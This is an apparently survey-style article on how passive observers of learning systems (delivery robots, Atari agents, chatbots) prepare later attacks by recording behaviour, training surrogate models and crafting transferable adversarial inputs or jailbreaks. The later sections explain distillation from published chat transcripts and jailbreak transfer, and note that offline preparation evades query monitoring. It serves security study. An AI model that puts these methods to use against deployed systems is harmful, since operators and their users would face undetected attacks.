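# Passive observation of learning systems as preparation for later attacks

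## What a passive observer is and why watching can matter

Passive observation of a learning system means recording what the system does or emits in normal use, without choosing its inputs or changing how it runs. A learning system is any system whose behaviour comes from data or experience, such as an image classifier, a chatbot, or a robot that learned to drive by trial and error, whether or not it is still learning. Security researchers study passive observation because it can help an opponent prepare an active attack, which is any step in which the opponent chooses or alters the system's inputs, training data or outputs.

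The distinction between passive and active attacks is older than machine-learning security. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines an active attack as an attempt to alter a system's resources or affect their operation, and a passive attack as an attempt to learn or use information from a system without affecting its resources. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, applied the distinction to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. They describe a passive attack as one that leaves the target's normal functioning undisturbed and aims to infer its model's parameters and configuration from how it responds to situations, while an active attack aims to manipulate the model's output. They argue that passive attacks matter because knowledge of an agent's internals may let an adversary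 launch further attacks "with more precision and efficiency". In 2018 this was mostly an argument, and their survey lists attacks on the confidentiality of such agents among the problems still to be studied.

Their definition classifies attacks by their effect on the target, regardless of who picks the situations. It is also broad. They describe extraction attacks during training as generally passive, but their simplest example is direct access to the training software or memory, which is closer to intrusion than observation. A passive observer in the strict sense has no such access and no influence over what the system encounters.

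### A delivery robot and a person at a window

Suppose a robot carries parcels along the pavement, and somebody at an upstairs window films it every day. At each moment the robot's state includes its position, what its cameras show and whether it is carrying a parcel. It takes an action, such as turning or stopping, and the world moves to a new state. During training the robot also receives a reward, a number that is high for a delivered parcel and low for a collision. Behzadan and Munir write this as a tuple $(S, A, R, P)$ of the states, the actions, the rewards attached to moves between states, and the probabilities of those moves.

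The robot's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action per state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The robot then takes the action with the highest value. An opponent who knew the robot's internal table of values could attack precisely, because they could identify the worst action in every state and the states where a mistake would reduce the return most.

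The person at the window has no such table. The film shows the robot's movements and surroundings from outside, so its view differs from that of the robot's own cameras.

### What watching adds to an attack

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a model responds wrongly. One common recipe is the Fast Gradient Method, which Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

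$$x^* = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

where $x$ is the original input (a camera frame, say), $y$ the correct response and $J$ a measure of how wrong the model's response is. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the response worse, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. Computing it takes the model's parameters.

An attacker without the target's parameters can compute the gradient on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also work on the target. Researchers call this transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker who has full access to one or more surrogates and sends the target no queries while preparing the examples.

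An opponent could train a surrogate from public data without ever watching the robot. Behzadan and Munir describe their earlier experiment, in which the attacker did roughly that by training a second agent on the same game. More than 70% of the altered inputs crafted on that agent also worked on the target. But the attacker had the game and knew the target's reward function. Behzadan and Munir also review experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which transfer attacks worked less well when the attacker did not know the target's training algorithm and settings. Outsiders to the delivery company start without any of this, and watching the robot is one way to make up for some of what they lack.

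The size of the shortfall depends on the system. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) studied five algorithms that learn from demonstrations and found most of them highly vulnerable, including to attacks crafted on one algorithm and applied to another. A rough surrogate might be enough to attack a robot of that type. By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) targets networks that send each other intermediate results as messages, and the attacker tampers with a message. Ordinary transfer was almost completely ineffective, because two networks that do the same job can encode their input in very different ways, even with the same architecture, data and training schedule. The proposed attack therefore requires first spying on the victim's channel, then training the surrogate until its messages resemble the intercepted ones.

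Even with a good surrogate, the opponent can't be sure an attack will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that without clear knowledge of the target's inner parameters, nobody can predict whether a given adversarial example will mislead it. It gives the example of an attacker who must fool an airport's face recognition and can't accept even an 80% chance of success. This uncertainty matters much less to someone who wants the delivery robot to stall and can try a different printed pattern on every lamp-post in the street. According to Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), causing one specific error also generally takes more information about the target than causing just any error.

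### Recording, inferring, using

Preparation by watching has three steps: recording, inference and use. The observer first films the robot from the window. At home, the observer then trains a surrogate on the film or works out which obstacles make the robot stop. Finally, the observer puts such an obstacle on the pavement. Shirey's glossary defines a closely related term, "off-line attack", in which the attacker takes data from a system and analyses it on another machine, possibly to prepare a second stage. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, later followed the same steps against simulated agents, copying each policy from recorded behaviour before attacking it.

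Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A month of film may contain too few unusual situations to learn from, and even a perfect surrogate is of little use to someone who cannot reach the robot's inputs. Inkawhich and colleagues describe an adversary who can only eavesdrop while preparing, but they assume that the adversary can alter what the agent sees during the attack. They say all current threat models of this type make the same assumption. Altering what the robot sees would mean changing pixels between the camera and the computer, which is much harder than filming from a window.

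Some attacks are less intrusive. Behzadan and Munir describe steering a vehicle that uses a learned policy by rearranging the obstacles on a road. In the simulations of *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot observes a human figure trained to behave in ways that lower the robot's reward. Some of these figures also harmed robots they had not trained against, though the effect varied from robot to robot. In one pairing, such a figure did more damage than the adversary trained against that robot. Observation can also cause harm without any active step. A competitor who copies the policy has already taken something of value, and inferring a person's private data is itself a harm.

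An observer who only watches or listens leaves no trace in the target's logs while recording and inferring, because filming sends the robot nothing and the surrogate trains on the observer's own computer. *Create Proxy AI Model*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, describes proxy models (another name for surrogates) as a way to simulate complete access to the target fully offline. The catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), notes that such preparation is difficult to mitigate because it happens offline. A company that limits how often customers may use its model, one of the defences Lohn discusses, or that looks for strange queries has no queries to count or inspect until the third step. Some threat models also omit passive observers. In a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev lists the attacker's capabilities as control over the training set, the model or the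 source code, and query access, none of which a person filming through a window has.

Ordinary network security has the same problem. MITRE's *Gather Victim Network Information* (2020) warns that victims may be unable to see much of this activity. It suggests looking for the intruder at related stages, such as initial access, and advises organisations to reduce the data available to outsiders. Some observers may still be detected, since somebody who downloads files from the company's own servers may appear in its access records, and the robot's cameras may record a person who is filming it.

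### What an observer can record

An observation channel is whatever the observer can record. The channels differ a good deal in what they could expose.

| Channel | For the delivery robot | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Film of its routes, stops and turns | The policy |
| Rewards, or events that stand in for them | Completed deliveries, repairs after collisions | The goal |
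| The system's own questions | Calls to a human operator for help | What it has yet to learn, sometimes the goal |
| Published outputs and documents | Technical blogs, the wording of its spoken replies | The model's identity |
| Parameter updates during training | Updates that robots in a fleet send to a server | The training data |
| Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | Bursts of traffic between robot and server | The users' activity, possibly the model's identity |

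Inkawhich and colleagues distinguish the first two channels. In their example, a vehicle sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which sends actions back on another channel, so encryption may hide one signal and leave another open. An observer who cannot see the rewards does not know the agent's goal and, in a game, cannot explicitly tell winning from losing. If the actions are hidden, the observer does not even know which actions are possible. States still reveal some information about the actions. In the video game Breakout, the paddle's shift from one frame to the next shows the agent's move, and film of a robot turning left shows a left turn.

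The quality of observation also matters. Behzadan and Munir point out that an adversary who knows the game Pong and sees the target's actions perfectly can predict future states and plan a sequence of disturbances, but that noisy or intermittent observation may make this planning infeasible. Someone watching a single street from a window, for example, would observe only intermittently.

The model's identity can help an attacker because many products run on the same few models. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that these products then share the same vulnerabilities. An observer who learns which commercial model produces the robot's speech can open an account with the supplier and look for weaknesses there, where the delivery company can't see it. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* describes a similar method, in which the adversary builds a stand-in from data and models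 representative of the target and tests attacks on it without interacting with the target.

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measures how much an attacker can learn about training data by watching, and how much more by interfering. It studies federated learning, in which several data holders train a common model by exchanging parameter updates through a server, without sharing their data. The attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in someone else's training set, and guessing would be right half the time. On one image classifier, a participant who only watched the combined updates was right 72.2% of the time, and one who also tampered with its own uploads was right 76.7% of the time. The server, which sees each participant's updates separately, reached 79.2% by watching and 82.1% by tampering, or 87.3% if it also isolated the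 victim from the other participants. So most of the advantage over guessing came from observation. However, these attackers could see the model's parameters, which someone watching the system from outside cannot.

The last channel in the table is a side channel, meaning the designer did not intend it as an output. For example, encryption can hide a message's content while its size and timing stay visible.

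### Border cases

A customer who sends a model ordinary queries and records the answers chooses the inputs and so is not strictly passive, although the literature often uses the word "observe" for this. Lohn says that the popular confidentiality attacks require the attacker only to observe inputs and outputs, sometimes just a few hundred or thousand times. But in one of those attacks, the attacker picks every input, starting with a random image and repeatedly adjusting it according to the model's answers. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* is more exact, describing an adversary who repeatedly queries the victim's model and uses the answers as labels to train a copy.

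An observer who chooses the inputs can create a situation instead of waiting for it. A customer can order a parcel to a house at the top of a long staircase just to see what the robot does, whereas the person at the window must wait until someone up there wants a parcel. The customer's order also goes into the company's records. The same holds for a buyer who runs the product as sold, alters none of its inputs and takes notes, because that buyer still decides where and when it operates. Neither customer is purely passive, even if no single query would seem odd to the company.

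A smaller difficulty is that an observer who is physically present can change the robot's behavior. If the observer leaves the window and stands on the pavement, the robot's cameras detect a pedestrian, and the robot may slow down or steer around them. The observer is then part of the state, and the record shows how the robot behaves near that observer.

### Two meanings of "passive"

A participant in federated learning is harder to classify as passive or active, partly because machine learning and cryptography use the word "passive" differently. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) found earlier work inconsistent on this point and compared the two senses in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*. In machine learning, a passive adversary only observes the legitimate updates and changes nothing in the training. In cryptography, a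 passive adversary follows the protocol, the agreed rules for who sends what to whom, which may well let a participant feed in any data it likes. A participant who supplies specially crafted training examples through the proper channel therefore counts as active in machine learning but passive in cryptography.

In cryptography, a passive adversary also sees more than a bystander does. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describe it as controlling one or more parties in the computation and seeing their private inputs, their random numbers and every message they receive. They concede that reading one's own messages "barely even seems like an attack". One reason they give for guarding against it is that someone may later steal honest parties' stored records, which would reveal everything those parties saw.

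A proof of security against this adversary shows that the corrupted parties learn nothing from the messages beyond what they could work out from their own inputs and outputs. It does not limit what the outputs reveal. A delivery company could train its robot under such a protocol without leaking any records to the other participants, but someone at a window could still watch the finished robot drive past every day.

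## Copying a policy from recorded behaviour and searching the copy for weaknesses

A film of the delivery robot records what the robot did in each situation. Imitation learning, a standard machine learning technique, can turn these pairs of situations and actions into a policy. Researchers first developed it so that machines could learn skills from human demonstrators, but it works just as well when the demonstrator is a machine whose owner has not agreed to the copying.

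In security research, extraction means copying a model from its behaviour. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue formally in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* that an attacker with a good enough imitation algorithm can extract a reinforcement learning agent, provided the copy comes from the same class of policies as the original. An attacker who wants to disrupt the original can then search the copy in private for inputs that make it fail.

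### From a recording to an altered input

The attack has four steps. The observer first records pairs $(s_t,a_t)$ of states and actions. Next, the observer trains a surrogate $\tilde\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning with the target's actions as labels, and it means minimising the imitation loss

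$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\tilde\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose the robot stopped at a kerb. That moment adds about 0.1 to the sum if the surrogate gives stopping a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the surrogate gives the recorded actions a high probability on average. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the observer fits a regression instead.

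The third step is to apply the Fast Gradient Method to the surrogate:

$$s_t^*=s_t+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta,s_t,\tilde a_t)\big)$$

where $\tilde a_t$ is the action the surrogate prefers. The attacker has no label for a new state, so Inkawhich and colleagues treat the surrogate's own choice as correct and look for the change that does most to make it less likely. They also use a variant that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, which caps the total size of the change and not the change to each pixel.

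Finally, the attacker adds the change to what the target receives. The first three steps can be done without affecting the target, but this one is an active attack. Inkawhich and colleagues, Behzadan and Hsu, and Chen and colleagues all include this step, so none of their results shows that observation alone causes harm.

### Why a rough copy can be enough

The usual explanation of transfer is that two models have similar decision boundaries, meaning that they switch from one answer to another at nearly the same inputs. Inkawhich and colleagues thought this condition too strict. Their proxies can learn a different task from the target's, and they hypothesise that a proxy only has to extract similar features from the input and use them in a similar way. For the robot, such features might be the edge of a kerb or the outline of a pedestrian. They write the ideal proxy $M$ for a target $T$ as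 the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x J_M(x_i)-c\,\nabla_x J_T(x_i)\big\|$$

The unknown constant $c$ allows the two gradients to differ in size as long as they have the same shape. An attacker can't compute this quantity because it contains the target's gradient, so the attacker has to guess which task would force a proxy to learn the right features.

A simplified case gives a sense of how rough the copy can be. Suppose the target stops whenever a weighted sum of pixel values, $\sum_i w_i s_i$, exceeds a threshold, and the surrogate uses weights $v_i$ of its own. An attacker who wants the target not to stop shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of $v_i$, which changes the target's sum by

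$$-\epsilon\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)$$

Only the signs of the surrogate's weights matter, not their sizes. Agents that play Atari games often receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If each of the target's weights has size 1, a surrogate with every sign right lowers the sum by $28{,}224\,\epsilon$. A surrogate with only 60% of the signs right still lowers it by about $5{,}645\,\epsilon$, which is more than thirty times the $168\,\epsilon$ or so that random signs typically move it in either direction.

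Real networks are not linear, and a surrogate may be wrong about the pixels that matter most. A copy's advantage over random noise also depends on the number of inputs. With four inputs instead of 28,224, an attacker who knows every sign can move the sum by $4\epsilon$, while random signs typically move it by $2\epsilon$, so even a perfect copy moves it only about twice as much as noise does.

### Four eavesdroppers on Atari games

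Inkawhich and colleagues tested their hypothesis on agents that played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They trained the agents with either DQN, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, or PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. They considered four adversaries, who all saw the game frames but differed in what else they could observe.

| What the adversary records | What the proxy learns to predict | Strength of the resulting attack |
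|---|---|---|
| States | The next frame | Generally the weakest, but close to the best in Breakout |
| States and rewards | The discounted reward still to come | Generally needs larger changes to match the best |
| States and actions | The target's next action | About as strong as a surrogate trained in the target's environment, in all four games |
| States, actions and rewards | Any of these, plus when to attack | Better than attacking at random moments, worse than timing by that surrogate |

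The benchmark in the last column is a second agent that learned the game from scratch with the same algorithm as the target, which an adversary can train only with unlimited access to the game. The proxy that predicts actions, called an imitator, needed no such access. Its attacks did comparable damage, even though it was deliberately given a different architecture from the target. In this experiment, a record of states and actions was roughly as useful to an adversary as access to the game.

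The frames-only proxy worked to some degree because each new frame partly reflects the agent's last move. In Breakout, the current frame and the agent's move fully determine the next frame, so learning to predict frames comes close to learning the policy. The other games contain objects that move independently of the agent, such as the opposing paddle in Pong or the fish in Seaquest, which makes the agent's moves harder to infer from the frames.

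Maps of which parts of the Seaquest screen influenced each model were consistent with this. The surrogate trained in the game had the map most like the target's, followed by the imitator. The reward predictor responded less to the agent's submarine and more to the objects around it. An iterative attack, which refines the change over several steps, performed unexpectedly poorly compared with the one-step method. The authors suspect that it fitted the change too closely to the proxy's peculiarities.

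An adversary who records all three signals can also limit the attack to moments when the choice of action matters. To find them, the adversary predicts the next frame for every possible action, estimates the value of each predicted frame, and converts the values into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The adversary alters the current frame only if the gap between the highest and lowest numbers exceeds a threshold. In Pong, this happens when the ball nears the paddle. Altering fewer frames should make the attack harder to detect.

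Each proxy trained on a buffer of 100,000 recorded pairs for 30 passes in batches of 64. The buffer was then refilled, and the process repeated until the proxy reached 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration means one batch, this comes to about 53 buffers and more than five million recorded steps. A delivery robot that chose ten actions a second would have to run continuously for about six days to produce that many. The proxies also learned from the exact frames that the agents received, which a camera at a window could not supply.

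For each of five attack strengths, the researchers averaged the target's score over ten episodes, which is not many for games with variable scores. They attacked only agents that had trained with random noise, because even small amounts of it badly damaged the performance of ordinary Atari agents. Otherwise, a fall in the score might have had nothing to do with the proxy.

### A copy that predicts well but attacks no better than noise

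Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues' *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) reported a result less favourable to the attacker. An observer without access to the agent's training environment watched 500 episodes of the trained agent, then trained a network on the sequences of states and actions. The copy predicted the next action correctly 97% of the time in Pong, 93% in CartPole and 86% in Space Invaders. Its accuracy in predicting the next ten actions was 97%, 83% and 82% respectively.

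But input changes crafted on this copy lowered the target's score hardly more than random noise of the same size did. In CartPole, they flipped the agent's actions more often than noise did, but the extra flips did not lower the score further. The paper concludes that earlier studies should have used random noise as their baseline.

In CartPole, a simulated cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and the agent receives only four numbers. The linear example above suggests that a copy would offer little advantage with so few inputs. That cannot explain the results for Pong and Space Invaders, where the input is an image. But these agents do not seem to have trained with noise, and Inkawhich and colleagues had found that such agents are fragile. If noise alone makes an agent fail, a carefully chosen change can do little further harm. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks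 became less effective as an episode went on, and they suspect that a disturbed agent soon enters states missing from the record.

Their copy was more useful for a narrower purpose, which they call a time-bomb attack. They altered one frame and tried to change the agent's action a chosen number of steps later. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the success of changes of up to 0.3 varied by game and by the agent's training algorithm. Changes above 0.7 succeeded more than 70% of the time against every agent they tried, but would be obvious to anyone who looked at the frame. The copy had learned from a DQN agent, but the attacks also worked on agents trained with other algorithms. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a truck that crashes five seconds after the attack, though causing a particular accident is much harder than changing some later action.

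### How many observations an exploit needs

Behzadan and Hsu varied the number of recorded observations, which matters to an opponent with little time to record. They used 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 observations of CartPole agents trained with DQN, A2C or PPO2, a version of PPO. A2C, like PPO, learns a policy directly.

Their attacker copied more than the choice of actions. The method, Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations, learns an estimate $\tilde Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action. Its training loss combines the errors in predicted rewards with a term for imitation,

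$$J_E=\max_a\big[\tilde Q(s,a)+l(a_E,a)\big]-\tilde Q(s,a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the action the target took and $l$ is zero for that action and positive for every other. The term disappears only when the recorded action scores higher than every alternative by a margin. After training on the record, the copy continued to learn by trial and error in a replica of the environment. The attacker therefore needed the replica and a perfect view of the rewards as well as the recording, and the smaller records had plenty of practice to supplement them.

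The attacker then exploited the copy in two ways. In one test, the attacker crafted small input changes on the copy and counted how many also changed the target's action. In the other, a separate perturbation policy learned when to interfere, and each time it interfered, the target took the action $\tilde Q$ rated worst. The study measured the damage as regret, the gap between the target's highest achievable score and its actual score.

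| Target | Observations | Successful transfers per 500-step episode | Regret under the perturbation policy | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 175.11 | 490.73 | 7.12 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 78.19 | 488.12 | 8.09 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 3.30 | 486.37 | 10.55 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 156.44 | 490.88 | 8.48 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 151.47 | 487.64 | 8.73 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 21.58 | 487.21 | 6.23 |
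| PPO2 | 5,000 | 173.94 | 490.23 | 8.73 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 112.96 | 487.23 | 7.76 |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 74.71 | 477.61 | 7.31 |

With a fifth of the observations, transfers against the DQN agent fell from 175.11 to 3.30, while regret hardly changed. The two exploits require different information about the target. The perturbation policy depends on identifying which of two pushes is wrong, and a crude copy is often accurate enough for that. If the maximum score is 500, a regret of 490 also means that the pole fell after about ten steps. The attacker interfered in most of those steps, and pushing the wrong way that often requires little precision. A small input change, however, transfers only if the copy and the target switch actions at nearly the same inputs, and the copy needs more examples to place that boundary accurately.

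However, the regret is stable partly because Behzadan and Hsu assume that every attempt to induce the worst action succeeds. In practice, the attacker would have to induce it by altering the input, and the transfer test suggests that doing this with a copy made from 1,000 observations would rarely work against the DQN agent. The transfer figures are also limited, because the study counts successes without reporting how many changes the attacker tried and doesn't compare the results with random noise.

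Preparing the second exploit also took more than passive observation. During training, the target policy itself chooses the action whenever the perturbation policy leaves the state unchanged, and the final score determines the perturbation policy's reward. Only the value function comes from the copy. The attacker would therefore have to run the real agent, interfere with it repeatedly and observe the results before the actual attack. Training against the copy instead might avoid this problem, but the published figures do not cover that case. The input-change experiment is closer to pure observation, except for its replica of the environment. The same authors also propose a defence in which the agent randomises some of its actions.

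*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, finds that most attempts to extend gradient attacks to unknown agents rely on imitation, but other methods need no copy of the policy. The survey describes one, Robust Sarsa, which learns the victim's value function from its recorded trajectories alone and then attacks that function.

### Operating the target

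Chen and colleagues extracted much closer copies, but their adversary does more than watch. It runs the agent in its normal environment and records the agent's behaviour without altering the states. This is a borderline case of passive observation, like the buyer who runs the robot as sold and takes notes.

The attack first identifies the algorithm that trained the target. For each of five algorithms, the researchers trained 50 agents, recorded 50 action sequences from each and taught a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. In CartPole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. It identified PPO in 99% of cases but ACER, a relative of A2C, in only 54%. It did better in Pong, where the agent has six possible actions instead of two. Changes to the target's learning rate, training time or network size lowered the CartPole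 average to between 71.6% and 80%, so the classifier did not depend on the target having one standard configuration.

The adversary then trains a copy with the same algorithm. A second network tries to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's, and the copy improves until the second network cannot. This method, generative adversarial imitation learning, requires the copy to practise in the environment. The adversary repeats it until the copy also matches the target's score, which reportedly usually takes only a few rounds if the algorithm is right.

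Their figure of 97% fidelity, for a PPO agent in CartPole, is the share of states in which the copy and the target had similar action probabilities, not how often they took the same action. For each state, the authors estimated how often each agent chose each action and measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. Agents that the authors trained separately with the same algorithm often behaved quite differently from the target, so the close match came from imitation and not just from the shared algorithm.

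In Pong, 1,000 input changes were crafted on copies or on agents trained with other algorithms, then applied to the target. More of them worked when the target and the agent used to craft them had the same algorithm. The copies failed to reproduce watermarks, unusual responses that an owner trains into an agent to prove ownership later. Watermarks appear only in states that never arise in ordinary operation, so the copies could not learn them.

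### Attacks from recorded behaviour since 2025

These targets were all small agents in simple games, but attacks built from recordings can also affect a physical robot. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers that had learned to complete a task while obeying safety limits, such as a maximum speed. For each target, the attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe operation and sent the target no queries during preparation.

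From the recording, the attacker builds three models. One predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The second is a policy that the attacker trains in a matching environment, and it serves as the surrogate. The third is a score, $\hat c$, that separates the situations in the safe recording from those that the attacker's own policy gets into. Nobody tells the attacker what counts as dangerous. The score treats situations that a safe controller avoids as suspect. At each moment, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that maximises

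$$\hat c\big(f(o_t,\tilde\pi(o_t+\delta))\big)$$

Here $\tilde\pi(o_t+\delta)$ is the action the surrogate would take given the altered observation, and $f$ predicts where that action would lead from the real observation. The attacker searches for changes to the observation that lead somewhere a safe controller would not go, whereas the older attacks only tried to change the action.

In simulation, the attack raised the average number of safety violations per episode from 1.14 to 124.80 on one driving task and from almost none to about 256 on two others, in episodes of up to 300 steps. It beat all the random disturbances in 12 of 15 combinations of task and attack strength. In one driving simulator, violations rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode while the task reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator who monitored only the reward might not notice the problem.

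The attack worked about as well with recordings of a different controller for the same task, with median damage 1.03 times that achieved using the target's own recordings. It apparently relies more on what safe performance of the task looks like than on the behaviour of one controller. Someone who could not record the delivery robot might therefore use recordings of a rival company's robot, or demonstrations that a laboratory had published, provided the task and the way the robot moves were the same. The study did not test transfer between tasks.

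The physical test used a small robot car on an indoor track. The attack drove the car off the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 runs under random changes of the same size and none of 20 runs without an attack. Two older objectives, which only push the action away from the intended one, drove it off in 10 of 25 runs using the same copied policy, so the choice of objective mattered a good deal.

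However, the attack required three things that a person watching from a window does not have: access to the car's software, an environment in which to train the surrogate, and recordings in the form that the controller receives. The software was assumed to be already compromised, and the attacker altered the compressed camera signal inside it without trying to fool the camera from outside.

Several other recent studies examine attacks that involve imitation. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) trains an imitator for each agent in a team and uses the imitators to craft input changes that steer the agents towards harmful actions. Kalra and colleagues tested attacks on robot policies learned from demonstrations. They report that when attacks built against one algorithm were used on another, the largest reductions in task success were 88%, 99% and 100%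 on three tasks.

An attacker can sometimes make better use of a recording than copying the policy. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) compared an imitator trained on 5,000 steps with an attack that never saw any actions. Their attack trains a network to predict what each agent in a team observes from what its teammates observe, then looks for input changes that make these predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents no longer agree about where things are. Across 22 tasks, this attack often matched or beat the imitator, and 1,000 recorded steps could be enough. The frames-only adversary of 2019 was usually the weakest of four adversaries. A similar restriction matters less with cooperating agents because the attacker can target their agreement instead of any one agent's decision.

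Andam and colleagues also tested an attacker who records nothing. This attacker adds a fixed pattern of equal-sized changes to each agent's input, with the patterns arranged to push the agents in unrelated directions. It often did as well as the imitator in a foraging game and a simulated warehouse, but in several StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise. Zhao and colleagues' warning about baselines therefore still applies. A falling score shows that an attacker can disrupt the system, but measuring how much the recording helped requires a comparison with attacks that don't use it.

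### Language models and published transcripts

An observer of a language model may not need to record its behaviour, because people have already published large collections of chatbot conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) cites two, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which each hold about a million conversations. Other people typed the questions, so an attacker who downloads the answers is a passive observer in the strict sense, and the company that runs the chatbot has no record of the attacker.

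The method is the same for a language model as for the robot. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the imitation loss trains the surrogate to predict the tokens that the target produced. Developers call this distillation. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), practitioners already train on the outputs of strong competing models.

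Transcripts of ordinary conversations omit some of what the model computed, including the probabilities it assigned to every possible next token. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) contrasts training on text with training on those full probabilities. Text can still carry information that a reader would not notice. In the paper's experiments, a model that had trained on benchmark questions passed on some of that knowledge to a student model that received only meaningless sequences of numbers from it. Somebody who checks a transcript for secrets before publishing it may therefore miss part of what a surrogate could learn.

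Many models now also reason at length before they answer. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show this reasoning in plain text, partly to discourage copying. A student model can still learn from substitute reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary. Students that learned from the reconstructions reasoned substantially better. Published conversations contain the questions and answers this method needs. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the answers of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's commercial model, and rewrites the reasoning in the style of the student's model family. The student then beat one that had learned from Fable 5's own reasoning at nearly every checkpoint. Both studies measure how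 capable the student becomes, but a capable student is not necessarily a good model for finding the target's weaknesses.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested that second question directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. The researchers tried 10,329 such prompts on 20 open models, ten times each, and checked which ones worked on which models. To measure how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts inside each model and calculated how far the two models' sets overlapped. No pair with high overlap had poor transfer, although some with low overlap had good transfer. This supports the claim from the Atari experiments that shared features can be sufficient for transfer. The models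 here were thousands of times larger than those in the Atari experiments and of a quite different kind.

The researchers then deliberately made a surrogate resemble its target. They collected the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the surrogate on them for one pass, adding some of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would not simply lose its safeguards. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In the pair with the largest gain, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the surrogate became more likely to work on the target, including new ones optimised on the surrogate. The researchers asked the target nothing harmful while preparing the surrogate, so a company watching for suspicious requests would have had little to find.

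This experiment is the closest available to an attack built from published transcripts, but Angell and colleagues chose the instructions, sent them to the targets themselves, and used open models as targets. A collection of strangers' conversations would contain repeated questions, uneven coverage and perhaps replies from several versions of a product, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain with such data. As with the robot, the attacker eventually has to interact with the target, in this case by sending it a prompt.

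It is also unclear how much an attacker gains from having transcripts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on a single open model, with no record of the targets, often worked on closed commercial models. Results in *TAO-Attack* (2026) suggest that attacks may work better when the open model resembles the target. Attacks developed on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations shared by users, succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but much less often on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Training on those conversations may have made Vicuna similar to GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the oldest of the four targets, so weaker safeguards could explain the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the attack using a version of Vicuna that was not trained on the conversations.

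## What a record of behaviour cannot show

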